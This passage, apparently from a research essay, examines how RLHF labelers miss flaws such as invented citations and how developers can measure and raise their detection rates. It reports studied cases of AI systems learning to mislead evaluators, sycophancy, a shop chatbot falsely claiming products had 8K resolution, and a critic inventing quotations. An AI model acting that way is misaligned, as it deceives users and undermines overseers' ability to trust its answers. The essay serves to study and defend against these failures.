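They also kept the new model and instructions but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn the task. The original drop in accuracy also depended on the older model or the older instructions, and the researchers didn't separate the effects of those two.

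The rerun covers only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model, which is not the setting that produced the 24.1-point rise. It also had no human evaluators. The policy still answers 28% of the questions incorrectly, and nobody has tested whether people accept fewer of these wrong answers.

On the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the policy to write dense programs that people find hard to check. They didn't retrain a model for this task.

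Wen's team replied that the restrictions were part of the design. Real evaluators can't check a long article against every answer in the time they have, so a reward model without access to the story stands in for them. It also pointed out that common training software shortens texts and that nobody had prompted or rewarded the model for deceiving people. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither restriction. They add that the judges in the earlier work it drew on had help, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations appeared in the story.

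The critics are right that the study is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. A policy that can't see the relevant text has no honest way to earn reward, and a competent developer would fix that. For the same reason, the 24-point figure shouldn't be used as a forecast.

The measurements of people are more reliable because the human evaluators had the passages. Even before training, they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers to reading questions. The reply also makes a fair point that labelers who miss a flaw produce a reward that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With such a reward, the policy's mistakes became more convincing. When the reward model could check the story, training favoured correct answers, as it should when a flaw is visible.

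### Preferences for agreement

Developers can also look for errors in comparisons that people have already made. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. It also found in existing data that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models preferred convincingly written sycophantic answers to correct ones "a non-negligible fraction of the time". That phrase doesn't specify whether the fraction is more than half, which matters most when retraining on fresh labels. If people prefer the sycophantic answer 30% of the time, fresh labels will still penalize sycophancy overall.

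Later results are less uniform. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far answers in three datasets validated the user's claims. The datasets were HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Bai and colleagues published; Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The last column below is calculated from their figures and excludes ties.

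| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable answer when they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 59% share would give the more agreeable answer a lead of about 0.36. But agreement is often right, and the lead was often largest where the user's claim was valid. Finding labeling errors therefore requires cases where agreement is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 points.

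The smallest of these differences could easily be due to grading mistakes, since the grader matched the majority of human checkers on about 92% of a test sample. The contrast with Chatbot Arena is much larger. Voters there pick whichever answer they like in an open contest, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this difference in task affects what people reward. A developer may therefore learn little about one group of labelers from a detection rate measured with another.

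### False claims in long texts

Expertise and motivation help less than one might hope when the text is long. For *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check research reports written by AI systems. Each specialist proposed questions from fields they had published in, then picked the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. Among the claims to check, the researchers hid some that they already knew to be true or false. Most of these were real sentences they had altered to make them false. The alterations included inventing references, crediting a finding to the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, and dropping an important qualification.

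The specialists classified 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four out of five of those claims contained an error, so a person who distrusted every one of them could have scored about 80%. The result also gives a rough range for the detection rate. If the specialists got all the sound claims right, they caught 51% of the errors. If they got all the sound claims wrong, they caught 76%. (This assumes that flagging an error in any way counted as correct.)

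Most labelers work under worse conditions than the specialists, who knew that the work contained hidden tests they had to pass for full payment. Huang and colleagues note that checking a single claim can take hours, and an ordinary labeler has minutes and may know nothing about the field.

A large study suggests that AI systems can sway readers who don't check what they are told. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), survey participants discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included champion debaters, and the AI systems shifted participants' opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. The experts in this study did the persuading, so it doesn't show that experts are easy to persuade.

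Participants could hardly tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Persuasion was associated with the number of checkable claims, about as strongly for false claims as for true ones. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters.

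If labelers respond in the same way, a policy could raise its reward by putting more claims into an answer, whether or not they are true. The comparison is loose, because participants gave their own political opinions and nobody asked them to look for errors. The AI systems' persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. That fading would not help a developer if labelers changed their minds only after submitting their labels.

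### What the usual quality checks miss

Developers check their labels mostly by comparing them with other labels. They measure how often labelers agree with one another and how often the reward model predicts the labelers' choices on comparisons held out from training. As the earlier example showed, agreement can't reveal a mistake that labelers share. Held-out comparisons from the same pool can't reveal it either.

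Labelers who catch a fifth of invented trials prefer the answer with the invented trial 64% of the time, as calculated earlier. Suppose a developer tests two reward models on set-aside comparisons of this kind. One always scores the answer with the invented trial higher, so it predicts the labelers' choice 64% of the time. The other always scores the honest answer higher and predicts their choice only 36% of the time, so the developer will discard it and keep the first.

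A reward model's accuracy also falls slowly as other kinds of labeling errors increase. Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) randomly reversed some of the HH-RLHF labels and trained reward models on the altered dataset. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference between the scores of the better and worse answers fell faster. It halved at 16% reversed labels in a smaller model and at 33% in a larger one. With half the labels reversed, picking the highest-reward answer from up to 64 candidates was no better than picking at random, although the reward kept rising with the number of candidates.

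A fluent justification is poor evidence that a labeler compared the answers carefully, so asking labelers to explain their choices is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Wu had 50 participants compare pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet, as "specific and accurate". The experiment measured how often people miss a swapped choice and did not measure how often they miss a false claim.

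An audit can also look for signs of shared errors in the labels themselves, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes for errors caused by strain or exhaustion. If a labeler's preferences change during a working session, or after many distressing prompts, the timestamps should show it. If many labelers' preferences change together just after new instructions arrive, the cause is probably something they share. The evidence for such an error is weaker if preferences stay stable after the auditor accounts for differences in topic, instructions and model version.

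The paper proposes a plan but has no data on real labelers. Its method also detects only errors that vary over time. Labelers who never look up citations will accept invented trials at any hour, so timestamps won't reveal the problem. When preferences do change, the audit can't establish whether the earlier or later labels were better, so the developer also needs some cases with known answers.

### Planting known flaws

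The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant flaws, as Huang and colleagues did in their specialists' work. To test for invented trials, a developer could write 200 answers that cite trials known not to exist, pair each with an honest answer to the same question, and mix the pairs into the labelers' usual tasks. The developer would then count how many of the invented trials the labelers noticed.

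Suppose they flag 50 of the 200. The estimated detection rate is 25%, and the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

$$0.25 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{200}} \approx 0.25 \pm 0.06$$

The true rate probably lies between 19% and 31%, below the 37.5% required in the earlier example, so new labels from these people would reward invented trials. Halving the margin of error to 3 points would take about 800 planted flaws.

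The margin is wider if each labeler sees several plants, because careful labelers catch more of them than careless ones. The correction is the same one used earlier for labelers who judge alike. If 20 people judge ten plants each, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 plants carry as much information as 105 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 8 points.

Some of the 50 catches may also be luck. The developer can check by planting pairs in which the cited trial is real. If labelers flag 15% of the real trials as invented, they would presumably also flag 15% of the invented trials they didn't detect. The rate of true detection $d$ then satisfies $d + (1-d) \times 0.15 = 0.25$, so $d$ is about 12%. Without these controls, a labeler who flags every citation as invented would appear to have perfect detection.

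Labelers who are asked to flag invented trials will find more of them than they otherwise would, so the developer can count which answers they choose instead. If labelers prefer the answer with the invented trial in 120 of the 200 planted pairs, that is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the labels favor the flaw. This count doesn't show whether labelers missed the invention or saw it and didn't mind. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting the effect of retraining the reward model, but it does for choosing a remedy, and a few follow-up interviews could settle it.

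Other details can distort the result:

- **The competing answer.** It should be one that the policy might realistically have given. An invented trial has an advantage over an honest admission that the evidence is thin, but much less of one over an answer that cites a real trial.
- **How common the plants are.** In the *DeepFact* study they made up a quarter of the items. Labelers who keep running into false citations may start to check them, and the measured rate will then exceed the rate in ordinary work.
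- **Different versions of a flaw.** An overall rate of 25% could mean that labelers catch every invention of one kind and none of three others. With only 20 plants of each kind, the margin for each is up to 22 points.

The developer should also keep the planted pairs out of the training data or label them correctly. Otherwise the test would train the reward model to score invented trials highly.

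### Checking real answers against gold labels

Planting only works for flaws that someone has thought of, but a gold-label audit starts from the policy's real answers. The developer takes a sample that the labelers have already judged, has someone check it by a more reliable method, and compares the two sets of verdicts. A literature search can reveal invented trials, and a much larger set of tests may reveal faulty programs. Wen and colleagues ran this type of audit, taking their gold labels from the answer key and the full set of tests.

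Such audits need many answers when a flaw is rare. If 2% of answers cite an invented trial, checking 1,000 answers turns up only about 20 with the flaw, too few for a useful estimate. Sampling more heavily from high-reward answers makes sense because training moves the policy towards them. The developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating how common the flaw is overall.

The person who supplies the gold labels can be wrong too. Wen and colleagues point out that developers often rely on reading a few answers themselves, and an answer that fools labelers may also fool them. In the *DeepFact* study, specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% on a first pass to 90.9% after four rounds of judging disputes, in which an AI system challenged an existing verdict and presented its evidence. But errors that no AI system challenges would stay in the gold labels.

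Mistakes in the gold labels tend to make labelers look better than they are. In a hypothetical set of 200 invented trials, half are easy to recognise and half are hard. Labelers catch 40 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones, so their detection rate is 25%. The expert finds 95 of the easy ones and 45 of the hard ones, but misses the other 60. If labelers do equally well within each group on the trials the expert found and the ones the expert missed, they caught about 42 of the 140 the expert found, and the audit would report a detection rate of 30%.

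### Why planted flaws may be easier to catch

Training favours the versions of a flaw that labelers miss, but a person planting flaws doesn't know which versions those are. A planted sample can therefore accurately measure how often labelers catch planted flaws and still overestimate how often they will catch the flaws they face after training.

Suppose invented trials come in a clumsy version that labelers catch 80% of the time and a plausible version that they catch 10% of the time. The developer plants equal numbers of each and measures a detection rate of 45%, which is above the 37.5% threshold, so the flaw appears visible. Labelers who miss an invention prefer the answer containing it 80% of the time, as before. The clumsy version then wins 16% of its comparisons with honest answers and scores 1.66 points below them, while the plausible version wins 72% and scores 0.94 above.

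The policy then trains against a reward model that has learned these scores. The table shows what the labelers would see after one round if the policy started by producing equal numbers of both versions.

| Optimization strength ($1/\beta$) | Plausible share of all invented trials | Labelers' detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 93% | 15% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 10% |

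The labelers haven't changed, but the version they usually recognise has become rare.

The human results from Wen and colleagues fit this pattern. The model's mistakes before training had not been selected for getting past anyone, so they are a rough stand-in for planted flaws. Evaluators rejected about 70% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 52% of those it wrote after. The drop on the reading task was larger, but the missing stories make it harder to interpret. Neither result shows how large the difference would be on another task.

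Other researchers had shown that a probe of a model's internal activity could detect when a deliberately sabotaged model was writing bad code. In the same study, Wen's team built a similar probe. It worked well on the sabotaged model but did little better than guessing on the wrong programs written by their own trained model. A detector that passes a test with artificial flaws may therefore fail on flaws that arise in training, although this result concerns a single method and comes from the same disputed training runs.

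Planted flaws can also be too hard to detect. An expert trying to write undetectable fabrications may produce subtler ones than the policy ever learns to produce, and the measured detection rate will then be too low. But the bias towards easy flaws should grow as training continues, because the policy keeps changing while the planted set stays fixed.

A developer can reduce this bias by using flawed answers from the policy itself instead of artificial ones. When a gold-label audit confirms that an answer cites an invented trial, the developer can put that answer back in the queue for labelers who haven't seen it. Its flaw came from the same training as the flaws the labelers need to catch. The collection will still lack any flaws the experts missed, and the developer has to renew it after each refresh because the next policy may produce fabrications that are harder to spot.

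## What can labelers be given so that fresh labels expose the flaw?

Labelers who catch 20% of invented trials don't have to become perfect checkers. In the magnesium example, a retrained reward model begins to penalize invented trials once labelers catch more than 37.5% of them. If an aid reveals a share $h$ of the flaws that labelers now miss, the detection rate rises from $d$ to

$$d' = d + (1-d)\,h$$

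If labelers detect 20% of invented trials unaided, an aid that reveals 22% of the ones they miss brings them to the threshold. An aid that reveals half of the missed ones raises the detection rate to 60%. Answers with invented trials then score 0.75 below honest ones, compared with 0.58 above without an aid.

The formula assumes that labelers object to the flaw once they see it. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers saw that the summaries were copied and approved them anyway, so they needed different instructions. The aid's benefit can also shrink over time, because further training favours flaws that labelers miss even with the aid.

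### More evidence and more time

The simplest aid is a record of what the policy did. The white lines in the robot hand's scene worked this way by making depth visible. In the software example, the agent could hide a failed installation because it controlled what went into the log. If the developer keeps a second log that the agent can't edit, labelers can see that a hidden failure is worth −5 (with $r = 1$), which is below the −4 of an honest error message, so ordinary comparisons favour honesty. For the magnesium question, a program could look up every cited trial and print the result beside the answer, which costs far less than paying labelers to search.

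Such aids expose only flaws that contradict the record they provide. A lookup can show that a cited trial doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real trial to notice that the answer misreports its results. Test results expose only the bugs that the tests trigger, and some of the wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Giving labelers more time is expensive and may help less than expected. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per example. Language models still caught far more of the bugs that other contractors had planted. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors writing short reviews. They also mention that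 some bugs were difficult and that the contractors had gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries. At 50 minutes each, 10,000 judgements take about 8,300 hours, compared with 500 hours at three minutes each.

### Judging advice by its consequences

Some flaws are hard to see in an answer but become obvious when someone acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore collect feedback after the consequences are known. Their method, *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), uses a language model to simulate the consequences because real ones can be slow or harmful.

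In ordinary RLHF, a labeler who rates advice has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the expected value of what happens when the user acts. In simplified notation, Liang and colleagues compare

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

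Here $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what the user believes about the world after the conversation, and $P$ is the distribution the simulator uses. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic. If the simulator isn't given the conversation, the chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

The main experiment takes place in a simulated shop. A user needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot sees a table with three products and their features, but the user has to ask. Llama-3.1-70B played the user, judged the conversations and simulated the outcomes, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons per task. The researchers trained smaller Llama chatbots under three conditions:

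- **Immediate feedback.** The simulated user compares two conversations before learning how either purchase turned out.
- **Partial hindsight.** The user first learns something about the outcome, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
- **Oracle hindsight.** The user first receives all the available information about the outcome.

To measure true utility, the researchers scored buying nothing as 0 and buying a product without the required feature as −1. They scored a suitable purchase as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

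With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With partial hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together, and in the same example the chatbot said that no television met the requirement.

The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained with either immediate feedback or partial hindsight.

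| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. Retraining the reward model on those ratings would not have pushed the dishonest chatbot to change. However, people in this study only tested the finished chatbots, and a language model supplied the training labels.

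The shop is also an easy case because a purchase can be checked against a table of features. To judge the advice about magnesium, the simulator would need accurate information about whether the tablets work. If it has learned the same optimistic claims as the labelers, it will predict that the user sleeps well, which will make the invented trial look even better. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors because it can't influence them. But the chatbot could still learn to steer users towards decisions that the simulator overrates.

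Hindsight also fails to expose flaws that don't affect the outcome. For example, an invented trial that supports a true conclusion does the user no harm in the simulation. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information, so someone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase wouldn't have found out. Each comparison also needs extra model calls to simulate the decisions and outcomes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in many stages.

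### Critiques written by a model

Labelers may have all the evidence they need and still not know where to look. A *critic* is a language model that reads an answer and writes comments on its possible errors. McAleese and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained a critic for code called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, in three steps:

1. Contractors edited subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
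2. The same contractors ranked three model-written critiques along with their own description of the bug.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning.

If contractors rating a critique can't tell whether an objection is correct, they may reward a convincing false one, and the critic then learns an exploit of its own. Planted bugs help because the contractors who planted them know what a good critique should mention. When the researchers left out the planted bugs, contractors agreed with one another less and the resulting critics were much worse.

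CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code unaided. On natural errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but labelers had already caught those errors, so the planted bugs are better evidence about hidden flaws.

Critics also invented bugs and complained about trivial problems more often than people did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit or delete them, their reviews were more thorough than unaided reviews and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. This filtering is important because if a critic regularly objects to a certain kind of sound answer and labelers believe it, the new labels contain a new systematic error. McAleese and colleagues mention this risk. They did not train a policy on labels from assisted contractors, because the experiment would have been too expensive.

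*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when critiques improve labels. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, then argued for its solution. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In some runs, the strong model also acted as an independent critic that could agree or disagree with the solution.

The critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong model and a judge. In those three, it raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally, although one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The share of incorrect solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is the right kind of improvement for a refresh, because labelers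 reward a flawed answer when they accept it.

In the other two pairings, the critic made almost no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that these critics were no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The judges also checked less themselves when a critic was present. In one pairing, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Because they tested only five pairings, the researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis. A developer can test it by planting flaws and measuring whether the critic catches more of them than the labelers do and whether the labelers check its objections.

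### Debate between two models

In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their judges. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest result with people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due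 to chance.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labels that are right 41.3% of the time give the false statement a reward 0.35 higher than the true one. The debate raised accuracy to 57.6%, which would reverse the order and put the false statement 0.31 lower. But the starting accuracy is partly artificial, because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. The percentages are also consistent with a group of 92 people, which would make the margin of error about 10 points, so the final accuracy isn't clearly above 50%.

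*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result for people judging claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

Debate is less reliable when the judge is a model. In Carro and colleagues' tests without artificial beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Results with human judges are therefore a poor guide for developers who use models as labelers.

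Persuasive style can also sway people in a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had changed one side's speeches to exploit a common bias, for example by adding jargon or making them longer. On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only debates in which the change had swayed at least one of six language models, so a typical change might have less effect, but training a policy to win debates would also select for whatever sways the judge.

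Kenton and colleagues, whose policy had learned to fool a fixed judge, also tested debate during training, with the same policy acting as a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

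Kenton and colleagues also report some less successful attempts. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. With a weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was criticising, although letting the solver reply improved the judge's accuracy. In preliminary tests, critics that didn't train alongside the policy did no better than having no critic. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, without a critic, led to faster exploitation than showing one. This last result is a concern for RLHF, which usually relies on such comparisons, but it comes from a small model judging mathematics.

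A full debate takes more resources than a single critique. Liu and colleagues paid each participant \$4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, which covered one verdict, a practice round and questionnaires. In training, Kenton and colleagues used only about half of each batch to improve solutions and cut the learning rate to a quarter. For labeling alone, a full debate may not be worth the extra resources. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the pairings where critics helped, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time with or without the later rounds, so one critique provided nearly all the benefit.

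### A second labeler with different blind spots

Suppose two labelers each miss 80% of invented trials. If their errors are independent, both miss the same trial $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the time. If they always miss the same trials, both miss 80%. In between, the share that both miss depends on the correlation $\rho$ between their errors. If each misses a share $m$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

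The table shows how this affects the reward model if the honest answer wins whenever at least one labeler notices the invention. When neither notices, the answer containing the invention still wins 80% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | Both miss | At least one catches | Flawed answer wins | Its lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 36% | 51% | +0.05 |
| 0.07 | 65% | 35% | 52% | +0.08 |
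| 0.56 | 73% | 27% | 58% | +0.34 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 64% | +0.58 |

Even two fully independent labelers fall just short of the 37.5% threshold, but three would catch 49% and reverse the preference. This works only if the developer marks the flawed answer as worse whenever at least one labeler catches the flaw. Adding the second labeler's choices to the training data would leave the flawed answer winning 64% of comparisons, however correlated the labelers' errors are, because each choice would still come from someone who catches 20%.

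False alarms also increase when one labeler's flag is enough to decide. If two labelers each wrongly flag 15% of real trials and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will flag 28%. The developer then has to pay for a third check on disputed answers, as well as for the second label.

Language models are cheap second labelers, but they often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the choices of model judges with trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. Together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

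Stronger judges made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on one dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Errors by leading models from different companies were about as correlated as errors by models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap between the errors of accurate models, but found that a shared developer or architecture increased the overlap.

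Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the trusted labels, since accurate judges will all appear wrong when a trusted label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues say their experiment doesn't identify the cause. The correlations also cover all kinds of errors, so the correlation for a particular flaw, such as invented citations, could be higher or lower.

Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. Combining six leading models with five small ones roughly doubled the independent information but didn't always improve the majority vote. On one dataset, the mixed group was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. A weak judge with different blind spots may therefore be more useful for flagging answers than for voting on them.

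A different type of judge may still have the same blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with instructions meant to prevent a suspected cause of those errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, and cost three times as much.

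People may have more varied blind spots than copies of one model. When Carro and colleagues combined participants' choices after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before a final choice did not improve accuracy further. When copies of one model had to discuss and reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, partly because judges in the minority tended to give in even when they were right. Developers should therefore record each labeler's choice before any discussion.

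The best second labeler may be one who works differently from the first. If neither looks up citations, both will miss many of the same made-up ones, but a labeler who always looks them up will catch made-up citations that the other accepts. Testing a proposed pair on a small set of cases with known answers can show whether the two make different mistakes.

### What should happen to the old labels?

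Even after labelers can see more, their old labels still contain their earlier mistakes. In the three-round example, the invented trial had won 64% of about 6,260 old mixed pairs. It won only 16% of the 540 new pairs judged by better-equipped labelers, but the old pairs outweighed them.

One remedy is to give the old labels less weight. If each old label counts for a fraction $w$ of a new one, the two sides balance when

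$$w \times 6260 \times (0.64 - 0.5) = 540 \times (0.5 - 0.16)$$

This gives $w \approx 0.21$, so the reward model starts to penalize invented trials only when each old label counts for less than about a fifth of a new one. Applying that weight to the whole dataset would also discount sound labels about matters such as tone. The developer can limit it to comparisons in which an answer cites a trial, since a citation lookup wouldn't have changed the labels on the others.

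Relabeling old comparisons takes fewer judgments here because they include so many mixed pairs. If the better-equipped labelers relabeled about 1,450 of the old mixed pairs, chosen at random, the invented trial's overall share would fall to 50%. Achieving the same effect with new answers would take nearly 48,000 comparisons. Relabeling all 6,260 old mixed pairs would bring the share down to 16%.

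McAleese and colleagues provide some evidence that old labels contain errors worth correcting. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second labeler reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

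The comparison doesn't show how much the critiques improved people's judgement. CriticGPT chose the answers that people reviewed in the first group, so those answers may have been worse to begin with. Some reviewers may also have believed false objections, since there were no gold labels to check them against. McAleese and colleagues don't report retraining a reward model on the corrected ratings.

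Using a critic to choose which labels to review saves money, but errors the critic fails to detect stay in the data. Reviewing only the answers that labelers rated highly misses good answers that they underrated. Checking a random sample of the remaining labels against gold labels can catch both kinds of error.

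## Can a reward model learn more than its labelers can see?

A reward model generalizes from its labels, so it might learn something that the labelers missed. It usually starts as a language model trained on far more medical literature than any labeler has read. If labelers catch some invented trials and reject those answers, the reward model might learn to give low scores to answers that cite invented trials, including those the labelers missed. This is the most serious objection to the argument, because it could hold even if labelers are fooled.

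### What fits the labels best?

The reward model could also learn to predict what labelers notice. Both kinds of learning lower the scores of inventions that labelers catch, but only the kind described in the objection also lowers the scores of inventions they miss.

The invented trial from the earlier example has two versions. Labelers usually catch the clumsy version, which wins 16% of its comparisons with honest answers, and usually miss the plausible version, which wins 72%. The table compares three possible reward models, assuming the training data contain equal numbers of both versions. It shows each model's average loss on these labels, the $-\log P$ that fitting minimises. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69.

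| What the reward model does | Clumsy version's lead | Plausible version's lead | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts what labelers notice | −1.66 | +0.94 | 0.52 |
| Gives all inventions the same score | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.69 |
| Penalizes all inventions as heavily as the clumsy ones | −1.66 | −1.66 | 0.90 |

The reward model the developer wants fits the labels worse than guessing does. With enough of these labels, training will instead favour a reward model that predicts what labelers notice.

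The objection can still hold if the reward model can't tell the two versions apart, or if training stops before it learns to. All inventions then share one score, which is negative as long as the clumsy version makes up more than 39% of the mixed pairs. But if the reward model distinguishes the versions even slightly, the policy will shift towards the plausible one. In the earlier example, the clumsy version fell to 7% of inventions after one round of fairly weak training. At that share, a single score for all inventions would be +0.76.

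A developer can also leave out misleading labels. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, note that it can make sense to show people only behaviour they can evaluate correctly. This is the idea behind *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which a model learns from easy cases and then handles hard ones. Here, the developer would train the reward model on clumsy inventions only. Plausible inventions would have no labels, so their scores would depend on which feature of the clumsy ones the reward model had learned to penalize. If it penalizes citations of trials that don't exist, plausible inventions also lose points, but if it penalizes silly journal names, a plausible invention scores as well as a real trial.

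This approach requires someone to know which cases the labelers can judge. An ordinary refresh also undermines this approach, because the current policy's answers increasingly contain the plausible version.

### Students that outperform their teachers

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from *weak-to-strong generalization*. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The weaker models stood in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The strong models often became more accurate than the weaker models that had labeled their training data.

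*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* reports the same effect for written answers. The researchers had small models write database queries, replies to instructions and solutions to mathematics problems, then trained larger models on this output. The larger models did better than the small ones, so they had avoided some of their teachers' errors. But they had also learned others, because they did much worse than the same models trained on correct solutions.

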